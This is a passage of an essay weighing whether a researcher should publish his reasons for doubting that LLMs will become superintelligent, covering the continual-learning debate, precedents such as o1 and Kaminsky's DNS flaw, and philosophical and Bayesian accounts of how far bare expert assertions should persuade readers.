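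The companies may not all be working on the same problem. Noeri's system improves the instructions, the tools and the choice of model for a customer's task, and changes the model's weights only where that is worthwhile. A person has to approve each change. The product may be very useful, but it is far from a machine that teaches itself a new science.

*Prosaic Continual Learning* (2026), another forum essay, argues that developers may not need a breakthrough. A model could write notes at the end of each task and read them before the next. In the essay's example, a model has room for a million tokens, keeps half free for its current task, and does ten tasks a day. If each task adds 1,000 tokens of notes, the notes fill the other half in 50 days. By then the company might have released a better model that could compress them. According to the essay, current models aren't very good at writing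 or using such notes, but companies can train them to improve.

Even when a gap is named, developers won't all try to close it the same way. A developer who hears "continual learning" might redesign the network, retrain it every week or give it better external memory. If Byrnes has a particular mechanism in mind, many developers will settle for another that is easier to build and that customers want.

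AI developers therefore learn almost nothing from one more unexplained statement that LLMs will fall short, even if it is still news to the alignment researchers Byrnes wants to reach.

### Whether companies will search before LLMs stall

Alexander doesn't expect the leading companies to take a risk on a new paradigm while larger LLMs keep getting better. If progress stopped, he would expect a few months of confusion while the companies tried out the proposals they already had. Scaling would then resume, using whichever proposal worked.

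Companies have already started looking for other approaches, though. Transformer reports that OpenAI hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, to study new architectures, and that DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft have all worked on models that generate or simulate worlds. This doesn't really contradict Alexander. Paying some researchers to explore is cheap compared with staking the next flagship model on an untested design, and it gives a company proposals to draw on when it needs them.

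If Alexander is right, the bare conclusion will never be much use to a large company. While LLMs keep improving, its managers can point to results that seem to refute the conclusion, and once LLMs stall, everyone can see that without being told. A mechanism would be most valuable at that point, when companies had chips, money and staff ready and were deciding which proposal to try first. This is a good reason for Byrnes to withhold the mechanism even if no company would act on it today, because a published explanation would still be available when LLMs stalled.

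The conclusion could matter more if it persuaded a company to begin a serious search early. Suppose that LLMs will stall in three years and that finding a replacement takes one year of serious effort, whenever that effort starts. A company that starts today finds the replacement in one year, instead of the four it would take if it waited for the stall. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a single unexplained statement causes a company to start today, the expected acceleration is less than three hours. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected acceleration is eleven days, which is no longer negligible. But there is little reason to think the chance is near that high for executives who have already heard the same claim from LeCun and Sutskever.

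LLMs might also do the searching themselves. They could fall short of AGI and still be good enough researchers to invent whatever comes next. Some people expect automated AI researchers within a year or two, in which case what humans had published would matter less. Marblestone, like Byrnes, is doubtful, and thinks it will be too hard for LLMs to leave the current paradigm any time soon.

### Results announced without the method

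People have sometimes announced a technical result but kept the method secret, and others have worked out the method within months or even days. These cases are the best reason to think that a short statement can reveal a lot.

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, an LLM that reasons at length before it answers, and gave paying users access to a preview. It didn't publish the training method. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a preview of a similar model 69 days after OpenAI's announcement. It released the finished model, R1, after 130 days, on 20 January 2025, along with the weights and a paper explaining how it had trained the model.

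OpenAI had revealed more than this suggests. Its announcement said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, the written steps the model takes before answering. The announcement included graphs showing that accuracy rose with more training and more time to think, along with several full examples of the model's reasoning. This disclosure is at least level 3 on the scale used earlier, since it names the ingredient. Competitors could also test the preview to see how well it worked.

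In February 2024, seven months before OpenAI's announcement, DeepSeek had already published the reinforcement-learning algorithm that it later used for R1. It still had to experiment with other methods. DeepSeek reports in the R1 paper that it tried grading each reasoning step separately and searching through a tree of possible steps, but had trouble making either work at scale. OpenAI's announcement probably helped by showing that a big investment in this area would be worthwhile. Outsiders can't tell how much of the work DeepSeek would have done anyway, so they can't say how much time the announcement saved.

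The announcement seems to have mattered more in an earlier case from computer security. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Several software makers released patches together on 8 July. Kaminsky asked other experts not to speculate publicly about the details until he presented them at a conference on 6 August. On 21 July the security researcher Thomas Dullien, known as Halvar Flake, published an essentially correct guess. A security firm that already knew the details then posted them, apparently by mistake, and attack code was public within days.

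The flaw made it easier to forge DNS answers. When a DNS server asks for an address, it attaches one of 65,536 identification numbers and accepts an answer that carries the same number. An attacker can try to guess the number and send a forged answer before the real one arrives. Experts had known about this for years, but the server stored the real answer, so an attacker who failed usually had to wait for it to expire before trying again. Kaminsky realised that an attacker could avoid the wait by asking about one made-up name after another under the same domain. Each name gave the attacker a new chance, and a forged answer about a made-up name could also carry a false address for a real name in that domain.

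The patches were a large clue. They made an attacker guess a second number as well, so anyone could infer that the problem involved forging answers. But DNS was about 25 years old by then, and no one is known to have assembled this attack before Kaminsky. It would be a remarkable coincidence if Dullien had been about to find it anyway. Experts knew from the announcement that there was a flaw to find and could work out from the patches where to look.

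Kaminsky and OpenAI both announced that something worked. DeepSeek knew from o1, which was on sale, that the kind of model it wanted could exist. Dullien knew that the trick he was looking for was simple enough for one person to have found. Byrnes's bare conclusion that LLMs lack something reports no success, and a developer who reads it doesn't learn whether a remedy is close or where it might be.

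Byrnes's longer statements in 2025 are more like Kaminsky's announcement, because he said that a solution exists and roughly where to look for it. But Byrnes has only a theory, while Kaminsky had a working attack, and software makers took it seriously enough to release patches. Guesses are also much faster to check in computer security. Dullien's readers could try his idea on a test server the same day, while a guess about the cortex could take years to check.

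## A limitation argued in the open: imitation learning and continual learning

Byrnes has published his reasons for claiming one limitation of LLMs. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, he argues that a system trained to copy a learner won't acquire the ability to learn from that training. Readers disputed the argument step by step in the comments, which they could hardly do with the claims he hasn't explained.

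### "Real" continual learning

Byrnes uses "real" continual learning to mean more than the lifelong improvement called for in *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay on the state of the field. His central examples are a deep Q-network, which learned to play Atari video games in 2013; AlphaZero, which learned board games in 2017 by playing against itself; and the human brain over a lifetime. Each has a way to choose its next action and at least one rule for permanently changing its weights to improve later actions.

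The deep Q-network is the example his argument relies on. It looks at the screen and estimates, for each possible move, how many points will follow. After making a move it calculates how wrong its estimate was:

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the estimate for making move $a$ in situation $s$, $r$ is the reward that followed, $s'$ is the new situation, and $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later points count for less. Suppose the network's estimate for a move was 5 points, the move scored 1, and the estimate for the best next move is 6. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the error is $1 + 5.4 - 5 = 1.4$, so the network adjusts its weights to raise the first estimate. This procedure is called temporal-difference learning. The network starts with random weights and becomes skilled through a very large number of these adjustments, without being shown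 examples of good play.

Byrnes wants "real" continual learning to include the ability to start from nothing and discover things that nobody has demonstrated. He also distinguishes information, which is about what is going on, from knowledge, which includes new ways of understanding the world. Each piece of knowledge can support the next.

Byrnes thinks people who discuss LLMs often overlook this distinction. When a model loses track of information, they suggest a longer context window, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently done, or a better system of notes. Byrnes replies that no set of notes could replace the 20 years in which a 15-year-old becomes a world expert.

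Amodei has described future AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Byrnes imagines sealing such a country off for the equivalent of 100 years. Human geniuses would develop new sciences and schools of philosophy in that time, but he thinks LLMs with fixed weights would not, however long their context windows were. He concedes that LLMs might match the humans over a single minute, because people can't learn much in a minute either.

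### Copying a learner

Byrnes then imagines a transformer watching a deep Q-network learn the video game Breakout. The network starts from random weights and improves over a million steps. The transformer learns to predict the network's next move, much as an LLM learns to predict the next token. The transformer's developers then freeze its weights and let it play by making whatever move it predicts.

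The transformer may play much as the network did. But a real deep Q-network can keep learning. Byrnes says the transformer wouldn't keep improving over the next ten million moves to the point where it played far better than anything it had seen, even if its context window held all of those moves.

His explanation depends on distinguishing two learning algorithms. The first trained the transformer to predict moves and has finished running. The second is the temporal-difference learning that the transformer is supposed to imitate. Since the transformer's weights no longer change, it would have to represent the network that temporal-difference learning trains in its activations, the temporary values it computes as it reads, and update that network millions of times there. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice, because the only practical way to find out what state a large learning algorithm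 will reach after millions of steps is to run those steps, which is no longer imitation learning.

He accepts that the copy would succeed under Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that searches all possible computer programs for those that fit the data and gives more weight to simpler ones. The deep Q-network is one of those programs. But no real computer can run this method. Ordinary training searches only the functions a transformer can compute with different weights, and ends with the one closest to the deep Q-network.

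Byrnes applies this to an imaginary man called Joe. An LLM can imitate Joe as he is today or as he would be after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. Byrnes doubts that it can imitate how Joe changes as he learns in a way that would still work if Joe spent years creating a field that nobody had written about.

The argument concerns how much learning a transformer can imitate, as well as what kind. Byrnes cites 2022 work by von Oswald and colleagues on how a transformer can imitate a small number of weight updates without changing its own weights. One reader said the post didn't explain how tight the limit was or where it came from, and the explanation came out in the comments.

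### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Another reader suggested that an LLM could learn by leaving notes for itself, such as a reminder of where to look the next time a certain bug appears. Programmers already rely on this. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes one such setup, in which every new AI agent on a software project starts by reading a short file and can search longer documents. It reports that this works "okay".

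Byrnes replied with a thought experiment. Suppose developers remove everything related to linear algebra from an LLM's training data, then put one or more textbooks on the subject in its context window and ask it hard questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model would fail.

A typical sentence in such a book connects one unfamiliar concept with another. The LLM has to make sense of it in one forward pass, a single run through the network's layers that produces the next token. It then starts the next pass with the same weights, so the sentence is as unintelligible as before. A human student would be just as lost on the first day, but her brain would change as she studied, and after a few weeks she could read the sentence with some understanding. Byrnes thinks her notes wouldn't help much if she could send them back to herself on the first day. He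 also thinks the notes Arthur Cayley made in the 1800s while inventing the matrix wouldn't help the LLM.

On this view, notes about a software bug work because the model already understands software from its training and can use the information in them.

Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run the experiment, so he offers indirect evidence. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, some people doing very original work report that LLMs fall back on familiar concepts, and LLMs have more trouble with unusual private software than with common tasks. These observations fit his theory, but they also fit the milder view that LLMs are still poor at learning from long contexts and could get better at it. The observations date from around the time of the post, so they may be less true of newer models.

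The experiment would also need a control. Removing linear algebra means removing much of physics, statistics and computer science, so the model might fail because its training was poor in general. Developers could train a second model on the same restricted data plus the textbooks. If only the second model could answer the questions, this would be good evidence that the knowledge has to be in the weights.

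Even that result wouldn't have settled the argument, because the reader who suggested notes agreed that current LLMs would fail but thought larger ones might eventually pass. To test that, developers would have to repeat the experiment as models grew and see whether the gap between the two closed.

### Layers and written reasoning

The two then worked out where they disagreed. In a transformer, each layer can use what the layer below it computed for the current token and for earlier ones. A result from layer 7 at the 12th token can therefore reach layer 8 at the 72nd token, but not layer 4. However long the text, no chain of reasoning within a forward pass can have more steps than the model has layers. Byrnes thinks some ideas have to be understood in order. For example, a reader can't make progress on eigenvectors, the vectors that a matrix stretches or shrinks without turning, before knowing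 something about matrices and how to multiply them.

The reader answered that writing removes this limit. When the last layer chooses a token, that token goes back in at the first layer and the reasoning continues. A model with $L$ layers that writes $T$ tokens can have a chain of $L \times T$ steps, or a million steps with 100 layers and 10,000 tokens. The model could work out what a matrix is, write a clear explanation, and use its early layers to absorb that explanation quickly on later passes.

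Byrnes replied that the model reads the notes "with fresh eyes" on each forward pass. Its notes are therefore like extra pages in the textbook, which probably explained matrices quite well already. If no book could make eigenvectors intelligible in one forward pass, notes the model writes for itself can't either.

Neither disputes that writing makes a longer chain possible, but they disagree about how much understanding can pass along it. A third participant pointed out that whatever the last layer has computed is reduced to a single token before it returns to the first layer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17$ bits. The 10,000 tokens in the example could therefore carry at most about 170,000 bits, whereas a network with a million weights takes 16 million bits to store at 16 bits per weight. The notes couldn't contain an updated copy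 of even that small network. But a useful explanation of matrices needs far less room than a network, so this calculation doesn't show that the notes would fail.

In a later reply, the reader added that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers, to try several versions, and to notice when it hadn't understood one. This might be messy and very inefficient, but so was the human invention of linear algebra. The reader also doubted that automating AI research would require learning on that scale, because people have already developed the main fields it draws on. If so, LLMs could have the limitation Byrnes describes and still be transformative.

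Another participant wrote that limited serial depth seemed to be the core of Byrnes's argument, and found it convincing. Human learning involves an enormous number of changes that build on each other, and an algorithm probably couldn't fit them into about ten steps of forming new concepts. The participant thought a more natural way to state the conclusion was that transformers can't learn continually while in use, even if developers train them on records of continual learning.

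A commenter elsewhere in the discussion argued more formally that a transformer with $D$ layers can imitate at most on the order of $D$ steps of gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting a network's weights in small steps, in one pass. The Breakout example involves a million steps, thousands of times more than a 100-layer model could imitate. The commenter concluded that Byrnes should blame the transformer rather than imitation learning, since the limit would be the same however developers chose the weights.

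### What Byrnes meant by "LLMs"

Byrnes also had to clarify which models he was talking about. A reader asked whether the post, which referred to "LLMs" throughout, was only about base models. Byrnes admitted that he had been "a bit sloppy" and separated several beliefs that he had run together:

1. LLMs get most of their power from imitation learning.
2. A model can't learn by imitation how to learn continually.
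3. It can't learn this through other training either, including reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.
4. An LLM can't make good use of many interrelated new concepts that are only in its context window.
5. A closed system of LLMs can't invent useful new concepts and get them into its own weights.

He said the post was mainly about the second, third and fourth. He needs the third because the second alone would not rule out that reinforcement learning had already solved the problem.

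Another disagreement was partly about words. One reader thought that a model could learn by imitation to run a continual-learning algorithm, and saw no reason in principle why this couldn't be practical. Byrnes asked what would be changing the weights. The reader, it turned out, was imagining a model that kept updating itself, and wanted to use imitation to find the right way to update it. Byrnes agreed that this could work in principle if engineers had already written down a family of continual-learning algorithms that included the right one. The reader wanted such a system for an alignment plan based on imitating a human who goes on learning.

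The same reader had been a prominent advocate of the view that learning in context isn't enough, but reported that relying on that view had made their predictions worse. They now leaned towards betting that modest changes, such as occasionally retraining a model on its own reasoning, would be enough.

### Evidence against the argument

In 2022, Laskin and colleagues introduced "algorithm distillation", which is close to the Breakout example. They trained a transformer on records of reinforcement-learning agents improving, hoping it would learn how to improve. Byrnes mentioned this work in a footnote and said he was hesitant to take it at face value.

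A commenter cited a later paper, *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, as a possible counterexample. Byrnes suggested cutting off the record of the teacher's training well before the teacher reached its best performance, then checking whether the student went on to do better than anything in the record. The commenter thought one of the paper's graphs already showed this. Byrnes replied that the student had probably seen more of the teacher's training than the graph displayed, and the commenter conceded that they had misread the graph.

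Byrnes compared the student to someone who watches a friend take an hour and 20 attempts to beat an opponent in a video game, then plays and wins on their own second attempt. The watcher has learned how to beat that opponent but not how to learn. This is a fair criticism of the graph, though it doesn't cover everything the commenter cited. OmniRL, a system trained on artificially generated tasks, adapted to unfamiliar ones, although it did no better than decent agents trained specifically for them.

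Another commenter reported a small experiment in which they trained a recurrent network, which carries a running memory from step to step, to imitate a standard method for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The training covered 50 rounds, and the network continued to learn until the 100th. This is a real case of learning how to learn by imitation, but a very easy one, because the method only needs to keep a count and an average for each machine and never has to form a new concept.

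Commenters also cited Doc-to-LoRA, which Sakana AI published in February 2026. A LoRA is a small set of extra weights attached to an existing model. Developers normally train these weights, but Sakana's system uses a second network to generate them from a document. Byrnes called such ideas "cool" but said they didn't qualify as real continual learning. His reason may be that the system stores what a document contains without building anything new on it. Another reader asked whether much larger sets of extra weights might qualify.

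Byrnes's definition implies a test, though it could look like a way of dismissing every counterexample. A system qualifies if it keeps improving over a very long run and discovers things that nobody showed it.

Byrnes's argument is harder to test against the progress that LLMs have already made. One reader worried that, ten years earlier, the same argument would have ruled out today's success at programming tasks that take a human expert eight hours, since people learn something about unfamiliar code while doing them. Byrnes replied that a person who had read two billion lines of code, day and night for 100 years, could do such tasks by recombining what they already knew. That may be true, but then only success with concepts missing from the training data would count against his argument. The linear-algebra experiment would test for that, which is a good reason to run at least a small version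 of it.

### The argument he leaves out

At the start of the post, Byrnes tells readers not to infer that LLMs are dumb, or that they can't possibly scale to superintelligence. He had said in 2025 that he believed LLMs would never become superintelligent, but he doesn't claim that this post proves it. To reach that conclusion from the post, a reader would also have to assume that superintelligence requires real continual learning, and that developers can't provide such learning by retraining an LLM on its own output, a method known as self-distillation.

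Byrnes believes the second premise, the last item on his list, but he called it "definitely off-topic". By the post's standards, a self-distilling LLM would count as a continual learner whether or not it worked in practice, because its code would keep changing its weights. A reader thought it might work and pointed to a mathematics system released two days earlier. Byrnes answered, "I'll bow out of that argument. Time will tell!" He did object that the system relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs, whereas people did mathematics long before such programs existed.

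Byrnes stopped at a similar point when a reader suggested letting a model learn something in context and then training a new model on the results. He said that such a system might or might not exist, but that this was beyond the scope of the post. The reader wrote that there was a limit to how far they wanted to go in "brainstorming capabilities improvements". Byrnes did not give that reason for stopping. He had described the post as making a "narrow, pedagogical point", which is enough to explain why he stopped.

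Whatever the reason for the omission, it matters to anyone judging Byrnes's larger claim. AI companies can retrain their models whenever they like, so retraining is an obvious possible way around a limitation that comes from frozen weights. The bare conclusion of 2025 depends on retraining not being a solution, and Byrnes hasn't published a full argument that it isn't.

### What the argument may have given away

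Byrnes's post explains the cause of one gap, which puts it at the fourth of the five levels of detail described earlier. The gap was already well known. Patel had called it a "huge huge problem" in June 2025, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, and Google's Titans design was more than a year old. The limited depth of transformers was also known, and the commenter who gave a formal statement of it described it as a tradeoff for being able to train them in parallel.

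Developers may have been less familiar with the argument that notes and long context windows can't replace changes to the weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* makes a more cautious version of this argument, suggesting that models learning in context probably recombine ideas they already have, while changes to the weights could form new ones. But in July 2026, Harrington, Saxena and colleagues wrote in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field still largely saw continual learning as a problem of managing context. If Byrnes is right, much of the work on managing context can't produce the kind of learning he has in mind, and his post gave developers a reason to try something else. It had evidently not persuaded most of them by July, four months after he published it.

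The comments are better evidence of the risk, because several readers began to suggest remedies once they knew the supposed cause. The participant who found the argument about depth convincing immediately asked what would happen if the first layer received the last layer's output for the previous token. Others suggested a very large running memory, or retraining models on successful results from long contexts. Similar ideas were already in print, so these suggestions probably gave developers little. But if the cause had been new, the discussion might have produced a new remedy too.

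Openness also had benefits for safety. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a conference keynote, points out that many methods for evaluating and aligning AI assume the model stays the same, so they aren't suited to one that keeps changing. Researchers can start developing replacements before anyone builds such a model, and it helps them to know whether it will learn by taking better notes or by rewriting its own weights.

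Byrnes expects someone to invent real continual learning eventually. He thinks it will be a recognisable learning algorithm, with explicit code for changing the weights, but he doesn't say what the update rule would be.

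## Whether a claim is credible without its reasons

Byrnes has argued publicly for one limitation of LLMs, but readers mostly have to take his word for the larger claim that LLMs will never become superintelligent. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. By a novice he meant someone who has no opinions on the subject, or none they trust enough to use. The problem goes back at least to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one.

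Some philosophers hold that a bare assertion deserves a little belief even if the listener knows nothing about the speaker. Tyler Burge, for example, thinks people are entitled to accept what others tell them unless they have stronger reasons not to. Goldman points out that this doesn't help when two speakers contradict each other. Byrnes says that LLMs will fall short and many people at AI companies say the opposite, so a listener has to find out something about the speakers. For example, a mathematical theorem stated by a stranger is more credible if the stranger is a professor than if the stranger is a nine-year-old.

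Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use:

- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rivals
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals of the experts by third parties, including degrees and other credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records.

A researcher who withholds the mechanism behind a claim leaves readers without the arguments for it. Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence, but track records depend on claims that have already proved right or wrong. A claim that AI will never be able to do something takes a long time to settle.

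Many of Byrnes's readers already know something about AI. A machine-learning researcher can check what he has published about transformers against their own knowledge, and trust him more if it seems correct. Goldman, following the philosopher Philip Kitcher, calls this calibration. It only works for subjects the reader already knows, and the same researcher may be a novice about the cortex, where Byrnes thinks the answer lies.

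*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, agrees that novices have little hope of settling an expert dispute by judging the issue directly, but questions whether they can reliably settle it by judging the experts. If neither method is reliable, a reader given only a conclusion should believe roughly what they believed before.

### What readers lose without the argument

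An argument can persuade a novice in two ways. The novice may understand the premises and see that they support the conclusion, which Goldman calls direct justification. This is difficult when the premises are esoteric, his term for claims whose truth only specialists can judge. A novice can also watch a debate. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes and the other rebuts none, the novice can infer that the first probably knows more. Goldman calls this indirect justification. He puts much less weight on speed and polish, because a well-coached witness can have both without knowing much.

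Byrnes's March 2026 post on imitation learning gave readers two kinds of evidence that a bare conclusion lacks. Some readers could assess his claims about the depth of transformers, and the rest could still see which objections he answered and which he didn't.

Debates can also mislead when one side has a reason to stay silent. A LessWrong commenter illustrated this in 2019 with an imaginary biosecurity expert, Alice, who avoids discussing biological weapons in public because she doesn't want to give terrorists ideas. Someone who thinks she exaggerates the danger writes a post arguing that these weapons are very hard to use and that countermeasures are a waste of money. Alice could refute the post by explaining how to kill thousands of people, but she would rather let the mistake stand. A novice applying Goldman's test would conclude that Alice had lost.

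Readers should therefore hesitate to count an unanswered objection against someone with a known policy of silence. But unanswered objections are also one of the main signs a novice can use to tell that an expert is wrong. A reader who makes this allowance for Alice must also make it for a crank with the same policy.

### How far an assertion should move a reader

Bayes' theorem gives a way to compare a bare assertion with an argument. It is simplest in terms of odds:

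$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Evidence that is equally likely whether or not the claim is true has a ratio of 1 and does not change the claim's probability.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that LLMs will fall short of transformative AI, or odds of 3 to 7. A researcher then says they will fall short, but keeps the reasons private. If people with correct theories and people with wrong theories do this equally often, the reader should stay at 30 per cent. If people with correct theories do it one and a half times as often, the odds become 4.5 to 7, or 39 per cent.

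Now suppose the researcher publishes the argument and other experts try to find flaws in it. Suppose also that the argument has a 60 per cent chance of surviving if the claim is true and a 10 per cent chance if the claim is false. Survival has a likelihood ratio of 6.

| What the reader learns | Likelihood ratio | Chance that LLMs fall short |
|---|---|---|
| A bare assertion, equally common from people who are right and wrong | 1 | 30% |
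| A bare assertion, more common from people who are right | 1.5 | 39% |
| An argument that survives inspection | 6 | 72% |
| An argument that fails inspection | 0.44 | 16% |

These numbers are all invented, and the ratio for a real claim is hard to estimate. Someone who has studied brains and learning algorithms for years is probably more likely to doubt LLMs if the doubts are justified. But someone with a wrong theory also believes it is right, so has the same motive to keep it secret. Millidge has seen supposed infohazards turn out to be old ideas, which suggests that people often overrate what they withhold. A ratio a little above 1 seems fair for someone as well informed as Byrnes.

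It is a mistake to give a respected author extra credit for the argument he would make if he could, as the last row of the table shows. Before publication, the reader should expect the argument to survive only a quarter of the time, because $0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.25$, so publication would most likely make the reader more sceptical. Averaged over both results, the reader's belief is still 30 per cent.

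A published argument may also go unchecked. In Navaie's pilot study of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Navaie was the only rater, and with a sample this small the true proportion of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28 per cent, but checking is evidently not routine. An argument that nobody has tried to break supports its conclusion less strongly than the ratio of 6 in the example implies.

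Whether the difference matters depends on what the reader has to decide. For example, a campaigner might stop supporting a pause on large models if LLMs were more likely than not to fall short. Raising that probability from 30 to 39 per cent would not change the campaigner's decision, but raising it to 72 per cent would.

### Counting the other doubters

Byrnes isn't alone. In June 2026 he named LeCun, Sutton, Marcus and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell among his "strange bedfellows" in doubting LLMs. Goldman shows when such company should make a novice more confident. If expert $X$ believes a claim $H$ and expert $Y$ agrees, the combined likelihood ratio is

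$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

where $X$ and $Y$ stand for each expert's believing the claim. Everything depends on the second fraction. If $Y$ is a disciple who repeats whatever $X$ thinks, both probabilities in it are 1 and the agreement adds nothing. The same is true if $Y$ repeats $X$ only 80 per cent of the time, as long as it is 80 per cent whether or not $X$ is right. A thousand such followers are worth no more than their leader.

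Agreement among experts is much stronger evidence when they reached the conclusion independently. If each assertion has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, two independent ones raise the reader's confidence in the claim from 30 per cent to 49 per cent, and four raise it to 68 per cent. Four or five independent assertions without reasons therefore provide about as much evidence as one argument that has survived inspection.

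The well-known critics of LLMs disagree about what is missing, so they clearly aren't followers of one another, and their agreement that something is missing is more impressive as a result. But where their theories conflict, some must be wrong, which suggests that people can reach this conclusion from mistaken theories. The critics also aren't fully independent, because they have all watched the same models make the same public mistakes. Goldman thinks it is extremely common for people in one field to have been influenced by the same third party. The commenters who agreed with Byrnes under his own posts probably add the least support, since people who share a writer's outlook are more likely to read him.

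The same questions arise about the larger group, who expect LLMs to succeed. They work for a few companies, read the same results and often know each other. Goldman warns that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent. A novice rarely knows enough about either group to compare them this way, and so learns little from counting the people on each side.

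### Credentials and interests

A novice can look up credentials easily, but they are a poor guide in this dispute. Goldman treats them as another form of agreement, because established authorities certify trainees who have mastered the methods and beliefs those authorities consider fundamental. This makes credentials useful for judging whether someone is a competent practitioner, but much less useful for judging a claim that the field's main method won't achieve what its leaders expect. Sutskever's career shows that he understands LLMs about as well as anybody, which makes his doubts harder to dismiss as ignorance, but it doesn't show that his undisclosed opinions about human learning are correct.

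Anyone judging Byrnes's argument would need to understand both machine learning and the cortex, about which even neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories. Praise from an expert in just one of these fields would support only half of the argument.

Outsiders can also discover a source's interests fairly easily. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 per cent of studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. The two groups of studies may have tested different drugs, but a favourable report is less informative when it comes from a source that rarely publishes unfavourable ones.

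Goldman thinks that if only one of two experts has a reason to distort the truth, a novice who knows nothing else about them should trust the other. Almost everyone in the dispute over LLMs has such a reason. Companies that sell LLMs benefit if investors believe in the technology. Sutskever's company benefits if investors believe that LLMs lack something and that he knows what it is. Byrnes has no product, and his prediction frightens him, so his motives are less obvious. But he has devoted his career to brain-like AGI, and much of that work would matter less if LLMs reached superintelligence first. He could be sincere and still overrate arguments against LLMs.

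These considerations are a reason to discount the companies' confidence more than Byrnes's doubts. They aren't evidence that LLMs will fail, since people with money at stake are often right.

### How to read silence

Readers sometimes assume that anyone with a good argument would have published it. Economists make a similar point about sellers who can prove the quality of their goods. Suppose ten researchers have arguments whose quality runs from 1 to 10. Each can publish without any downside, and readers assume that each unpublished argument is as good as the average unpublished one.

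Suppose researchers' arguments are rated evenly from 1 to 10. If everyone is silent, the average is 5.5, so researchers with arguments rated 6 or higher publish them to avoid being underrated. The average among the silent then falls to 3, which gives researchers rated 4 and 5 a reason to publish. The average falls again to 2, then to 1.5, until only the researcher with the worst argument is silent. Silence is therefore evidence of a weak argument when researchers lose nothing by disclosing.

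The result changes if each researcher loses the equivalent of 3 points by publishing. The researchers rated 9 and 10 still publish, and then the researcher rated 8 does too. The average among the silent is now 4, so the researcher rated 7 would gain 3 points by publishing and lose 3, and has no reason to publish. Seven researchers stay silent, and readers can't tell the worst of them from the best, who is nearly as good as those who published.

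The harm that Byrnes worries about depends on the quality of the argument, because a wrong theory of LLMs gives developers nothing to use. Suppose that publishing carries no penalty for the five researchers with the weakest arguments and an 8-point penalty for the five with the strongest. Nobody publishes, because even the strongest researcher would gain only 4.5 points before the penalty, and the weak ones prefer to be mistaken for average. Readers then can't infer anything about the quality of an argument from a researcher's silence.

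Researchers respond to the harm they believe publishing would cause, which they may overestimate. Someone who wrongly believes they have found the secret of intelligence will be just as reluctant to publish as someone who is right.

Outsiders also can't observe the harm that disclosure would cause. When a company keeps a design secret, people can roughly estimate what its competitors would gain from seeing it. The harm from publishing Byrnes's explanation would fall on the world at large, and nobody can estimate it properly without seeing the explanation. Navaie worries that an exception for infohazards could become "a cover for selective opacity". He would require anyone restricting research to state who could misuse it and in what way, how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether redaction or controlled access would be enough. Byrnes does part of this informally in his 2023 footnote.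 He says transformative AI might arrive slightly sooner, but doesn't estimate the size or likelihood of that harm.

A researcher who withholds reasons may also have no finished argument to publish. A researcher can have dozens of impressions that support the same conclusion but would take months to write up. Byrnes's description of his views as scattered across posts and comments suggests that this is at least partly true of him. Readers who assume he has a complete, unpublished proof are probably crediting him with something he hasn't claimed to have.

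Assuming that an unexplained decision has a good hidden reason can be expensive. In the 2019 discussion, a commenter recalled that the official case for the American Space Shuttle, that it would save money, obviously made no sense. By the commenter's account, Soviet planners assumed the Americans were rational, concluded that the Shuttle must have a secret purpose, and built a copy to be ready when they found out what it was.

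### Secret reasons for expecting AGI soon

The essay that prompted that discussion criticised secrecy about a different prediction. Its author described an AI organisation that said that AGI was probably coming within 20 years, that many of its reasons for thinking so were secret, and that revealing them would help people build AGI sooner. A colleague of the author called this "a really good lie", because nobody could disprove it.

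The author argued more broadly that predicting AGI soon attracts money, so people will tend to make such predictions whether or not they are consciously lying. One example was the Human Brain Project, which received €1.3 billion from the European Union. Its founder had predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019.

Commenters objected that a similar argument could discredit almost any prediction. One listed famous AI researchers who said publicly that AGI was far away, and wrote that many in the field feared losing funding and credibility if a hype bubble burst. Another said that someone could have written an equally compelling essay about bias towards long timelines. An AI researcher who summarised the essay then gave AGI a significant chance of coming soon without explaining why, which was exactly what the essay criticised. He left out his reasons because they were too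 complicated to convey in a few words.

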